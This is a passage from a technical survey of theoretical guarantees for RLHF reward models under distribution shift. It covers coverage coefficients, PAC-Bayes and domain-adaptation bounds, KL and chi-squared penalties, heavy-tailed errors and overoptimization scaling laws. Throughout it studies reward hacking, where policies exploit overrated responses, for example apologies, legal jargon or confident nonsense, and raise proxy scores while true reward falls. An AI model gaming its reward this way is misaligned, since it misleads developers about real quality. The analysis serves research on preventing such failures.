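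Tang and colleagues therefore separate the shift in prompts from the shift in policy. The overall coefficient is at most a prompt coefficient times a policy coefficient, where the policy coefficient is taken from the prompt on which the policy has changed most. Suppose medical questions make up 10% of the labelled prompts but half of the prompts in use, with the mix otherwise unchanged. The prompt coefficient is then 1.67, so with a policy coefficient of 3 the overall coefficient is at most 5. The split helps with diagnosis because each shift has its own remedy. A developer can label more medical questions to reduce the prompt shift, or limit how far the policy moves from the training data to reduce the policy shift.

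### Where the PAC-Bayes term enters

Tang and colleagues also prove a PAC-Bayes version for policies chosen after seeing the data. It limits the gap between the objective measured in training and the true one by the sum of three errors:

- a sampling error, from using a finite number of prompts and responses
- the shift error, which is the average coverage coefficient times the root-mean-square reward error
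- a clipping error, from capping extreme values in the KL penalty

The divergence between posterior and prior appears only in the sampling error. The compression penalties of 6 to 11 points for policies trained with a checking program are sampling errors. Shorter descriptions or more prompts would shrink them, and unlimited prompts would eliminate them, but the shift error would not change.

Applying a PAC-Bayes bound to the reward model instead would limit its disagreement with labellers, but not the other factor in the shift error. That factor measures error against the unobserved true reward, and a model with a small ranking error can still give scores that are far too high. The factor also depends on the constants that comparisons leave undetermined.

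A small change to the proof removes that last difficulty. Suppose the prompts stay the same and we ask only how much the policy gains over the reference policy. Any constant then cancels, and the gain in score differs from the gain in true reward by at most

$$\sqrt{\chi^2}\;\times\;\text{(root-mean-square error after subtracting each prompt's average error)}$$

This hardly changes the numbers when the shift is large. It still requires knowing how far the scores of responses to one prompt are from their true values, which we can infer from comparisons only under an assumption such as the Bradley–Terry formula. The calculations below therefore use a value for this error that someone would have to supply.

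### Best-of-n selection

Best-of-n is the convenient case because the coefficient has a formula. Rank the reference policy's responses to a prompt by score, and let *u* be the fraction that score below a given response. If there are no ties, best-of-n makes that response *n*u^{n−1} times as likely, because any of the *n* draws could produce it and the other *n* − 1 must all score lower. Averaging the square gives

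$$1+\chi^2 \;=\; \int_0^1 n^2 u^{2n-2}\,du \;=\; \frac{n^2}{2n-1}$$

so the coefficient is n/√(2n − 1). The same density gives a KL divergence of ln *n* − (n − 1)/n. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves that both expressions are upper limits under a mild condition on the scores, and that the KL formula is exact for suitably continuous ones.

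Suppose the reward model has a root-mean-square error of 0.1 on the reference policy's responses, which would be quite good on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column of the table gives the actual average error of one such model. It scores 99% of responses correctly and gives almost full marks to the other 1%, which are worthless.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Coverage coefficient | Bound on average error | Average error in the example |
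|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.51 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 2.87 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 5.68 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| 256 | 4.55 | 11.33 | 1.13 | 0.92 |

At *n* = 16, if the selected responses average a score of 0.80, the bound implies that their true reward averages at least 0.51. From *n* = 200 the bound is vacuous, because it allows a gap of 1 or more between two numbers that both lie between 0 and 1. At *n* = 256, for example, the allowed gap is 1.13.

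Little of the problem in this example comes from loose mathematics. At *n* = 256, there is a 92% chance that at least one of the draws is a worthless response with a high score, which the reward model then picks. For any large *n*, a reward model that overrates one response in *n* in this way comes within about 11% of the bound.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, reach a similar conclusion by another route, bounding how far best-of-n falls short of a better comparator policy. One part of their bound falls as *n* grows, because more draws are more likely to include a good response. The other part grows like √n times the root-mean-square error, and the √n factor matches the coverage coefficient up to a constant. They also construct problems in which the shortfall grows at that rate, up to logarithmic factors.

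A better selection rule can't remove the dependence on coverage either. Huang and colleagues prove a worst-case result for any algorithm that uses the reward model and samples from the reference policy. If the reward model has a root-mean-square error of 0.1, the algorithm can fall at least 0.25 short of a comparator whose coverage coefficient is at most 10, provided the reference policy allows such a comparator. They acknowledge that squared error may not be the tightest way to describe a reward model's mistakes, so their bounds may be conservative.

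The formulas can overstate the shift when a policy can give only a few distinct answers. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives an example in which the gap between the usual KL formula and the exact divergence is unbounded. If the reference policy answers a question only with "yes" or "no", each half the time, no selection rule can shift it by more than 0.69 nats, and the coefficient never exceeds 1.41. This helps little with the long answers that people usually want from a chatbot.

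### Ten nats of drift

Reinforcement learning has no formula like the one for best-of-n, but developers routinely track the KL divergence from the reference policy. That is enough to see how large the coefficient must be. The average of w² over the training distribution equals the average of *w* over the policy's own responses. By Jensen's inequality,

$$1+\chi^2 \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{D_\pi}\big[e^{\ln w}\big] \;\ge\; e^{\mathbb{E}_{D_\pi}[\ln w]} \;=\; e^{\mathrm{KL}}$$

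The coverage coefficient is therefore at least e^{KL/2}. At a KL divergence of 10 nats, it is at least 148. With a root-mean-square error of 0.1, the bound on the average error is then at least 14.8, even though the error can't exceed 1. To bring the bound down to 0.5, the root-mean-square error would have to be at most 0.0034.

Ten nats isn't extreme, because the divergence adds up over a whole response. For 200 tokens, it comes to 0.05 nats per token. Ackermann and colleagues plot some of their summarization runs on a scale that extends to 80 nats, where the coefficient would be at least 2 × 10^17. With an error of 0.1, the bound becomes vacuous by 4.6 nats.

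One problem is that the coefficient treats every response as unrelated to every other. Even changing the sampling temperature, without any training, can make the coefficient very large. Ackermann and colleagues sampled their training pairs at a temperature of 1 and evaluated policies at 0.01, which makes a model choose the most likely next token almost every time. If the reference policy gives the resulting 50-token summary a probability of e^{−50}, or about 37% per token, a policy that always writes this summary has a coefficient of e^{25}, or 72 billion. The reward model was probably trained on many similar summaries and may score this one accurately, but the theorem can't take that similarity into account.

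The exact coefficient is hard to measure. For responses, a developer can compute the ratio *w*, since both policies are language models that assign probabilities, and could estimate the coefficient from the average of *w* over responses sampled from the policy. But rare responses with enormous ratios may dominate the average. If one response in a million has a ratio of 10 billion, it alone raises the coefficient to at least 100, and a sample of 10,000 responses has a 99% chance of missing it. The KL divergence is easier to estimate but gives only a lower limit on the coefficient, and a certificate needs an upper limit. For prompts, developers usually have no model of the two distributions, so even the ratio is unknown. Neither Tang and colleagues' paper nor Huang and colleagues' paper reports a measured coefficient in its main text.

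### Assuming that large errors are rare

An exponential price isn't inevitable. Mroueh studies how much a policy can raise a reward for a given KL divergence, and finds that the answer depends on the reward's tails under the reference policy. The same inequality applies to the reward model's error. Suppose that for some σ and every λ,

$$\ln \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{\lambda(e-\bar e)}\big] \;\le\; \frac{\lambda^2\sigma^2}{2}$$

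where ē is the average error on the reference policy's responses. An error with this property is called sub-Gaussian, because large values are no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The change-of-measure step that begins the PAC-Bayes proof, with the policy in place of the posterior and the reference policy in place of the prior, then gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[e] \;\le\; \bar e + \sqrt{2\sigma^2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

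With σ = 0.1 and no average error to begin with, this bound is 0.30 for best-of-256 and 0.45 at a KL divergence of ten nats. Both values are informative, and the second replaces a bound of at least 14.8.

The bound's usefulness depends entirely on the assumption about tails. The reward model that overrates 1% of responses also has a root-mean-square error of 0.1, but the smallest σ that satisfies the condition for it is 0.33. The bound for best-of-256 is then about 1, close to the actual average error of 0.92. Without that assumption, errors between −1 and 1 guarantee only σ = 1, and the bound is vacuous after half a nat.

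It is hard to see how a developer could check the condition. A policy that has moved by ten nats may write only responses from a region that has a 1 in 22,000 probability under the reference policy. The developer would have to know how the reward model behaves in every such region, and ordinary test pairs would almost never come from any given one.

### Limiting the shift by design

Instead of measuring the coefficient, a developer can train or select in a way that keeps it small. Huang and colleagues replace the KL penalty with one based on the χ² divergence. The ideal policy for that objective is

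$$\pi(y \mid x) \;=\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\max\!\Big(0,\ \frac{r(x,y)-\lambda(x)}{\beta}\Big)$$

where the cutoff λ(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Here a response's probability grows in proportion to its score above the cutoff, and not exponentially. With scores between 0 and 1 and β = 0.05, no response becomes more than 21 times as likely. Since the average of w² can't exceed the largest *w*, the coverage coefficient is at most √21, or 4.6. A root-mean-square error of 0.1 then gives a bound of 0.46.

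The InferenceTimePessimism algorithm approximates this policy without training. It draws a batch of responses, uses their scores to estimate the cutoff, then accepts responses at random with probabilities proportional to the formula. Its guarantee matches the worst-case limit up to a constant and, unlike the guarantee for best-of-n, doesn't weaken as the algorithm draws more responses. But the best β depends on the comparator's coverage and the reward model's error, both of which may be unknown. A conservative β also leaves less room to improve on the reference policy.

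This approach makes the policy's coefficient known, so only the reward error is still needed, but it does not address changes in the prompts. *Distributional Robustness Bounds Generalization Errors* (Wang and Wang, 2022) discusses the general method of guarding against every distribution within a chosen distance of the one that supplied the data. The worst case over that set bounds the actual error only if the set contains the actual distribution. A small set may not contain it, and a very large one makes the bound too loose to use. A developer can keep a policy inside such a set but cannot do the same for prompts, because users choose them.

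### Bounds from domain adaptation

The coverage coefficient counts any change in the data, even one that makes no difference to the reward model. Work on domain adaptation, which studies classifiers trained on one distribution and used on another, measures the change through the classifiers themselves. Ben-David and colleagues proved the best-known theorem of this kind in 2010. For reward models, let *S* be the distribution of training pairs and *T* that of pairs written by the policy. Leaving out sampling error, every model *h* in the class satisfies

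$$R_T(h) \;\le\; R_S(h) + \tfrac12 d(S,T) + \lambda$$

The middle term is the largest difference between *S* and *T* in how often a pair of models in the class disagrees. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of the risks on *S* and *T* that any single model in the class achieves.

To prove the bound, let *h** be the model that achieves λ. On the policy's pairs, *h* is wrong only if *h** is wrong or the two models disagree. Their disagreement rate on those pairs is at most ½d(S,T) higher than on the training pairs. On the training pairs, they disagree only if at least one of them is wrong. Adding up these rates gives the bound.

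For a large network, the middle term can make the bound vacuous. If the network can distinguish the policy's outputs from the reference policy's, its class probably contains two models that agree on nearly all training pairs but disagree on nearly all new ones, which puts the term close to 1.

The PAC-Bayes versions by Germain and colleagues avoid this by looking only at models drawn from the posterior *Q*. On a two-way choice, draw two models independently. Let d(Q) be the chance that they disagree and e(Q) the chance that both are wrong. Counting the errors of both models gives R(Q) = ½d(Q) + e(Q) on any distribution, so

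$$R_T(Q) \;=\; R_S(Q) + \tfrac12\big(d_T(Q)-d_S(Q)\big) + \big(e_T(Q)-e_S(Q)\big)$$

Estimating the change in disagreement only requires running two reward models on the policy's outputs, but estimating the change in joint errors also requires labels. Suppose the models err on 25% of training pairs, and disagree on 10% of both the training pairs and the policy's pairs. The measurable part of the shift is then zero, but a disagreement rate of 10% is compatible with any risk from about 5% to about 95%. If all the models learned that confident answers are better, and the policy has learned to write confident nonsense, the models will make the same errors.

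Both theorems therefore depend on a quantity that someone must assume is small. This quantity is the error of the best single model for both distributions in Ben-David and colleagues' theorem, and the rise in shared errors in the PAC-Bayes version. One can estimate either quantity from labelled pairs written by the policy, but those labels would also support a held-out bound on the same distribution without either theorem.

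### Reweighting the old comparisons

Ackermann and colleagues try to repair the reward model instead of bounding its failure. When they retrain it, they multiply the loss on each old pair by an importance weight,

$$w(x,a,b) \;=\; \frac{\pi(a \mid x)\,\pi(b \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(b \mid x)}$$

which is how many times more likely the current policy is to write both responses. People's preference between two given responses doesn't depend on which model wrote them, so the weighted average of the loss on old pairs estimates the loss on new ones. With unlimited data, the weighted training finds the best reward model in its class for the current policy, and it requires no new labels.

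With limited data, if no weight exceeds *W*, their theorem limits the retrained model's excess loss on the policy's pairs to *W* times the earlier bound for training without a shift. Ackermann and colleagues generated 278,496 training pairs for each reference policy. With that many pairs, the bound at 95% confidence would exceed the largest possible loss once *W* passed 194, even if the complexity term were zero. Best-of-14 selection already makes some responses nearly 14 times as likely, so it makes some pairs nearly 196 times as likely.

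The largest weight is a pessimistic summary, but the average squared weight is also too large to help after a long training run. A weighted average over *N* pairs is roughly as noisy as an unweighted one over *N* divided by the average squared weight. Because each pair contains two responses, the average squared weight is at least e^{2KL}. At a KL of ten nats, this lower bound is 485 million, so 278,496 weighted pairs are equivalent to fewer than one unweighted pair.

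In their language-model experiments, Ackermann and colleagues therefore flattened the weights, usually by raising them to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of one million into 1.014. They point out that this brings back some bias. The theorem assumes exact weights, so it doesn't cover the resulting reward models. They used exact weights only in a two-dimensional toy problem.

The method still seems to help in practice. With a larger reward model as judge, summaries from a 1-billion-parameter policy beat the reference summaries in 73.6% of comparisons, up from 62.9% with ordinary training. Some of the improvement comes from penalising distance from the previous policy instead of the original one. In a single-run comparison, the win rate was 59.6% with ordinary training, 67.5% with the new penalty and the old reward model, and 71.7% with the full method, so about two thirds of the gain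 didn't require reweighting.

### A stability bound for linear rewards

Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* that theories that rely on recovering the reward's parameters need data covering every direction of the feature space, which high-dimensional data rarely do. They analyse the policy directly using uniform stability, which here means how little the policy's objective changes when one of the *n* training prompts changes.

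Their bound on the policy's shortfall from the best policy shrinks like 1/√n, apart from logarithmic factors, and this rate doesn't get worse as the number of features grows. The bound assumes that the true reward is linear in fixed features and that the training data satisfy a condition called feature coverage. Each prompt-response pair has a feature vector, and the training prompts determine a subspace in which the features of their available responses vary. Feature coverage requires every feature vector, including those for unseen prompts, to lie in that subspace except for a remainder that shrinks at least as fast as 1/n.

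This is weaker than requiring the data to span the whole space, and it lets data on one response inform estimates for similar responses, which the χ² coefficient does not. But the subspace must already contain almost all of the features of new prompts. The constant grows when the features vary much more in some covered directions than in others, and the paper doesn't evaluate it for a language model.

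For policies trained by gradient steps, the bound has an extra term that shrinks slowly with the number of steps. To match the 1/√n rate, full-batch gradient ascent needs about n² steps and stochastic gradient ascent about n⁴. With n = 10,000 prompts, that is about 10^8 steps for full-batch and 10^16 for stochastic.

Even if all this held for a real system, the theorem wouldn't certify a reward model. Li and colleagues state that they depart from the usual two-stage procedure and assume that ground-truth rewards are available during training. The policy in their analysis optimises the true reward, so there is no reward error for a shift to magnify. Like the compression bound for policies trained with a checking program, their result concerns new prompts. The experiments in the main text are simulations, including tests of the 1/√n rate with 24 and 32 features, in which the feature-coverage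 condition holds by construction.

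## Can a reward model with small error still produce a bad policy?

Suppose the reference policy gives an acceptable response to a prompt 99.9% of the time and a worthless one 0.1% of the time. Every acceptable response has a true reward of 0.5, and the worthless one has a true reward of 0. The reward model scores the acceptable responses correctly but gives the worthless one a 1. Its average error is 0.001, and only about 20 out of 10,000 test pairs would include the worthless response.

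Now a developer optimises the policy with a KL penalty of β = 0.05. The worthless response scores half a point higher than the others, so its probability relative to theirs grows by a factor of e^{10}, or about 22,000. The new policy gives it 95.7% of the time. The average score rises from 0.50 to 0.98, while the true reward falls from 0.50 to 0.02. With β = 0.1, the policy would give the worthless response only 13% of the time, but the developer can't tell from the scores which β is safe.

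Real reward models also overrate particular kinds of response. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies, which a policy can add to almost any answer.

### From small error to small regret

Regret is how much less true reward a policy earns than the best available policy. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove that if a reward model's expected error is low enough, optimizing a policy against it guarantees low regret. How low the error must be depends on the data distribution. They also prove that for any fixed level of error, however small, some realistic data distributions still allow high regret.

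A simplified case with one prompt shows how this works. Let ε be the reward model's average absolute error and *p* the probability of the rarest response in the data distribution. Suppose the policy always gives the top-scoring response *a*, although *b* is truly the best. Since *a* scores at least as high as *b*, the true reward of *b* can exceed that of *a* only by the sum of the errors on the two responses. Each has a probability of at least *p*, so that sum multiplied by *p* is at most ε. Therefore

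$$\text{regret} \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon}{p}$$

If the rarest response has a probability of one in a thousand, an average error of 0.0001 limits the regret to 0.1. If the rarest response is instead a 50-token answer with a probability of e^{−50}, limiting the regret to 0.1 requires an average error below 2 × 10^{−23}, which is too small to verify with any test set.

A reward model with small average error can still produce a bad policy. Suppose the model is accurate except that it overrates one worthless response by one point, and that response has a probability below ε in the data distribution. The average error is then below ε, but the policy prefers the worthless response. Collecting the data differently can't rule this out. Probabilities add up to 1, so among more than 1/ε worthless responses, at least one must have a probability below ε. For ε = 0.0001, that takes just over ten thousand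 worthless responses, and a language model can write far more. This doesn't show that training will produce such a reward model, only that average error alone can't exclude one.

Fluri and colleagues find that similar problems persist under the regularisation commonly used in RLHF. A KL penalty limits how much the policy can amplify a rare response. In the opening example, if the worthless response had a probability below 1 in 2.2 million under the reference policy, the optimised policy would give it less than 1% of the time. But that limit depends on the score having a maximum of 1. If scores are unbounded and β = 0.05, the policy gives even a response with a reference probability of e^{−50} more than half the time once its score exceeds every other response's by more than 2.5 points. Overrating the response by that much adds only about 5 × 10^{−22} to the average error.

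### Heavy tails and the KL penalty

How much a KL penalty helps therefore depends on how large the rare errors can be. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the score as the true reward plus an error. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding a level *t* shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of *t*. They prove that if the score has a heavy tail under the reference policy, some policies have an arbitrarily high average score and a KL divergence from the reference policy arbitrarily close to zero. When the heavy tail comes from the error and the true reward has a light tail, the average true reward of these policies is essentially no higher than that of the reference policy.

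One such policy raises the total probability of responses scoring above a high threshold *t* to *c/t*, for some constant *c*. For example, if the original chance of a score above *t* is 1/t², the average score is 2. Raising the chance of a score above one million to five in a million increases the average to about 12. The KL divergence from the original policy is only 0.00007 nats, because the new policy behaves as before in nearly every case. If the original chance of a score above *t* were e^{−t} instead, raising the average by ten points would require a KL divergence of at least 7.6 nats.

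The theorem doesn't show that training will find these policies. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed penalty coefficient, the score and the KL divergence are more likely to both grow, which might still raise the true reward.

They also prove a positive result. If the true reward and the error both have light tails and are independent, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit. Independence does much of the work here. In one of their counterexamples, the true reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 when the true reward lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The error averages zero at every level of true reward, yet selecting for ever higher scores mostly picks mediocre responses with large errors. (The paper gives the limit of their average true reward as zero, but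 it should be one, because the highest scores favour the top of that range. Either way, the true reward stops growing.)

Bounded rewards rule out the catastrophic case. If every score lies between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality implies that the average can't change by more than √(KL/2), so a policy needs a substantial KL divergence to raise its score much. The same limit applies to any loss of true reward on that scale. But the limit offers little protection once the KL divergence is large. In the opening example, the divergence is 6.4 nats, so the inequality allows the average to change by 1.8, even though it can't change by more than 1. A very high cap also makes little practical difference, because scores can still follow a heavy-tailed distribution up to the cap. Capping can also introduce errors. Kwa and colleagues point out that a trading agent rewarded for clipped profits has no incentive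 to avoid huge losses.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. With one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, they scored 16,000 responses from a chat model, and the scores were roughly normal. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that gave the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats and an average score only about 0.02 higher. This makes catastrophic heavy tails look unlikely in that model, though a search can't rule them out. Heavy tails may therefore not explain ordinary overoptimization. Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence between the error and the true reward explains it.

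### Pessimism about unfamiliar responses

In the opening example, the policy relied on a score for a response that the data barely covered. A pessimistic method lowers each response's score in proportion to the uncertainty about it. The data then need to cover a good policy but not every bad one.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao prove that, in some problems where rewards are linear in known features, choosing the top-scoring response leaves an expected regret of at least 0.1, no matter how many comparisons the developer collects. But under the same coverage assumption, a pessimistic version has a regret that shrinks like √(d/n), where *d* is the number of features and *n* the number of comparisons. The developer has to know the features and a limit on the size of the weights, and must assume that the reward is linear and that the data cover the responses a good policy would give.

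Zhan and colleagues (2023) also studied pessimistic learning from preferences. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that developers can't apply such algorithms to language models without departing from the theory or making unrealistic assumptions. Their alternative, χPO, changes one line of DPO, the method that trains a policy directly on preference pairs. It replaces the logarithm of the ratio π/π_ref with the ratio plus its logarithm, which amounts to adding a χ² penalty to the KL penalty.

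In the opening example, with β still at 0.05, a policy with both penalties would give the worthless response 0.9% of the time, compared with 95.7% under the KL penalty alone. The true reward would stay at 0.50. But the combined penalty would equally limit a rare response that really is excellent, making it only about nine times as likely, compared with 957 times under the KL penalty alone.

The main theorem limits χPO's shortfall from any comparator policy π* by a constant times

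$$V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where *R* is the range of the true reward, *V* the range of the implicit reward, |Π| the number of candidate policies and *n* the number of preference pairs. *C* is the comparator's concentrability coefficient, which is the average of π*/π_ref over the comparator's own responses. The learned policy's coefficient doesn't appear, because the χ² penalty cancels the error that it would otherwise magnify.

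This is an advance in theory, but the bound is loose. If the unspecified constant is 1, R = 1, V = 2, C = 2, and the candidates are all the policies that a 7,726-bit adapter can describe, then 50,000 pairs give a limit of 6.8 on a shortfall that can't exceed 1. Reducing the limit to 0.1 would take about 234 million pairs.

The theorem also assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry formula and that the candidate policies include the ideal one for the penalised objective. The best β depends on the comparator's coverage, and Huang, Zhan and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose β from data. A default value works for every comparator at once, but then *C* replaces √C in the bound. The Bradley–Terry assumption is hard to drop, because they prove that covering one good policy isn't enough for general preferences. On some problems, every algorithm falls short by a constant amount, even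 with unlimited data from the same source.

Their experiments compared χPO with DPO on summarization, using a 1-billion-parameter policy. GPT-4o judged how often the new summaries beat a baseline.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the standard setting in the first row, the difference is within the noise. χPO does better when the developer trains for too long or sets the penalty too low, but it doesn't prevent all decline. Its win rate at β = 0.05 fell by more than eight points between one pass and four.

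### A lower limit on true reward

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give a formula that comes closer to a certificate. They assume that the score has a correlation *r* with the true reward on the reference policy's outputs. Let G_score be the policy's gain in average score over the reference policy, and G_true its gain in true reward, each in standard deviations under the reference policy. Then

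$$G_{\text{true}} \;\ge\; \frac1r\Big(G_{\text{score}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

To prove this, we standardize both rewards and subtract *r* times the true reward from the score. The remainder has a variance of 1 − r² on the reference policy's outputs. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how far the remainder's average can move when the policy changes, as it did for the reward error in the coverage bound.

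If the right side is positive, the policy has earned more true reward than the reference policy. A developer can measure the gain in score and may be able to estimate the χ² divergence, but calculating *r* requires the true reward. Assuming a very low *r* to be safe doesn't solve the problem. The gain in score can never exceed √χ², so the largest possible value of the right side, as a fraction of √χ², shrinks to zero as *r* approaches zero.

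Correlation is also a poor measure of error on rare responses. In the opening example it is −1, because the acceptable responses are all equally good and only the worthless one differs. If the true rewards of the acceptable responses instead had a standard deviation of 0.2 and the model still scored them correctly, the correlation would be 0.99, but the model would overrate the worthless response just as much.

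Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can't always certify an improvement. For every *r* between 0 and 1, they construct a problem in which some policy improves both the score and the true reward, but the bound isn't positive for any policy. When an agent acts over many steps, a small change in each action can lead to very different situations, so the divergence has to cover the states the agent reaches as well as its actions. They prove that penalties on actions alone can't, in general, give a comparable guarantee.

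In their RLHF experiment, a large reward model stood in for the true reward and a smaller one supplied the scores. The reference policy earned a true reward of 16.37. Training without a penalty reduced it to 9.16, while the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and the best χ² penalty to 16.94. The difference between the two penalties is smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty. The researchers also picked the best penalty strengths using the true reward, which a developer couldn't do. A follow-up, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), uses the same framework and makes the same assumption about *r*.

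### Measuring the decline

Using one reward model to stand in for the truth goes back to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Measuring true reward with human judgements throughout many optimisation runs would have been too expensive, so the researchers treated a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the truth and used it to label comparisons. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, optimised against the proxies, and tracked the gold score.

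Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Two formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The constants α and β are fitted separately for each method and depend on the proxy, and β here is unrelated to the KL penalty. Setting the derivatives to zero gives the point where the gold score starts to fall. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^{α/β − 1} and returns to its starting level at 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence. The formulas describe a slower decline under reinforcement learning, which matches the paper's finding that reinforcement learning both optimises and overoptimises more slowly per nat.

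Larger policies gained less from optimisation, but their gold scores peaked at about the same KL divergence as those of smaller policies. Adding a KL penalty allowed a higher proxy score at a given divergence but didn't measurably improve the gold score, so in that experiment it was no better than stopping at the same divergence without a penalty. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score.

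In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) updated the experiment with current models. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached at any *n*.

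Their theory predicts how this peak should grow. It treats the true rewards of different responses as independent normal variables with standard deviation σ. For *M* comparisons and a KL divergence of at most *K*, the gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where *p* is the chance that a given response is relevant to a given prompt. The *K* part is the inequality for light-tailed errors from the previous section, applied to the true reward itself. The other part follows from counting. *M* comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and under the independence assumption they reveal nothing about any others. A policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of roughly 2pM relevant responses, and the expected maximum of that many normal variables grows like the square root of the logarithm.

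The measured peaks followed this pattern closely. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation. A line in ln M fit almost as well, explaining 99.0%, though the difference between the two fits was statistically significant for the larger proxies. Either way, returns from extra data diminish rapidly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(ln M) by only 40%. The pattern also held when the researchers added noise that changed a third of the labels.

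Their analysis also describes a reward model that can't be overoptimized on average. If each score is the expected true reward given the comparisons, the average score of any policy equals its average true reward. It would score an unfamiliar response close to the overall mean. But calculating these scores requires knowing the correct distribution of true rewards in advance, and the equality holds only on average over rewards drawn from that distribution.

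Overoptimization also occurs when the true reward is the correctness of a checkable answer. Huang, Block and colleagues used an open reward model to select answers to grade-school mathematics problems. As the number of sampled answers *n* grew, best-of-*n* accuracy first rose and then fell, while the reward model's scores for the chosen answers remained high. The accuracy of their pessimistic algorithm levelled off instead of falling.

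*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a sharper decline in a model trained on legal questions with a proxy reward. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 50% to 33%. On a larger set of 320, training turned 141 correct answers into wrong ones and corrected only 4. The responses became longer and contained more citations and legal jargon. The logged KL divergence at step 45 was 0.007 nats. If that covered whole responses, accuracy could have moved at most 6 points from its starting level, so the figure is probably an average per token. A developer who took it as the total for a response would badly underestimate how far the policy had moved.

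### Worst cases and typical cases

In both theory and measurement, true reward at first rises roughly as the square root of the KL divergence, and the theory allows for a later decline. They differ on how soon that decline becomes a concern. The table applies the bound by Laidlaw and colleagues to best-of-n selection with a correlation of 0.9, assuming normally distributed scores. The last column gives the actual gain if the score and the true reward are jointly normal. All gains are in standard deviations.

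| n | Gain in score | Guaranteed gain in true reward | Gain in true reward, jointly normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.66 | 1.59 |
| 64 | 2.34 | −0.10 | 2.11 |
| 256 | 2.83 | −2.32 | 2.54 |

At *n* = 16, the bound certifies an improvement, but less than half the improvement in the normal case. By *n* = 64 it certifies no improvement, and at *n* = 256 guaranteeing any would require a correlation of at least 0.97. The bound has to cover the case where the errors are concentrated among the highest-scoring responses.

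Neither column describes real reward models well. In the jointly normal case, the true reward is always 0.9 times the gain in score and never declines, but experiments since 2022 have repeatedly found a decline. Yet moderate optimisation usually helps, even where the guarantees no longer apply. In the RLHF experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues, both kinds of penalty raised the true reward at suitable strengths, and the true reward collapsed when there was no penalty. The worst-case bounds are therefore much too pessimistic for mild optimisation, but they correctly imply that strong optimisation can wipe out the gains.

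The fitted curves are more accurate than the bounds but can't replace them. Finding the peak requires α and β, which the researchers estimated from the gold scores of policies that had already passed the peak. Aouad and colleagues' formula gives an upper limit on the benefit, but a certificate requires a lower limit. Gold models are also imperfect stand-ins for people. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't report a policy trained directly on their gold model because they found that enough optimisation could exploit that model too.

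### What benchmark accuracy predicts

Developers rarely have a gold reward, so they often choose reward models by their accuracy on a benchmark of labelled responses. How well this works depends on how they use the model.

A reward model's accuracy is a useful guide to how well it performs in best-of-n selection. *RM-Bench* (2024) used reward models to select answers from a 13-billion-parameter policy in programming and mathematics, and the models with higher benchmark scores generally produced larger improvements. Malik and colleagues also report a strong link between RewardBench 2 scores and best-of-n results. This makes sense because best-of-n chooses among responses from a fixed policy, which is close to RewardBench 2's task of picking one correct response out of four.

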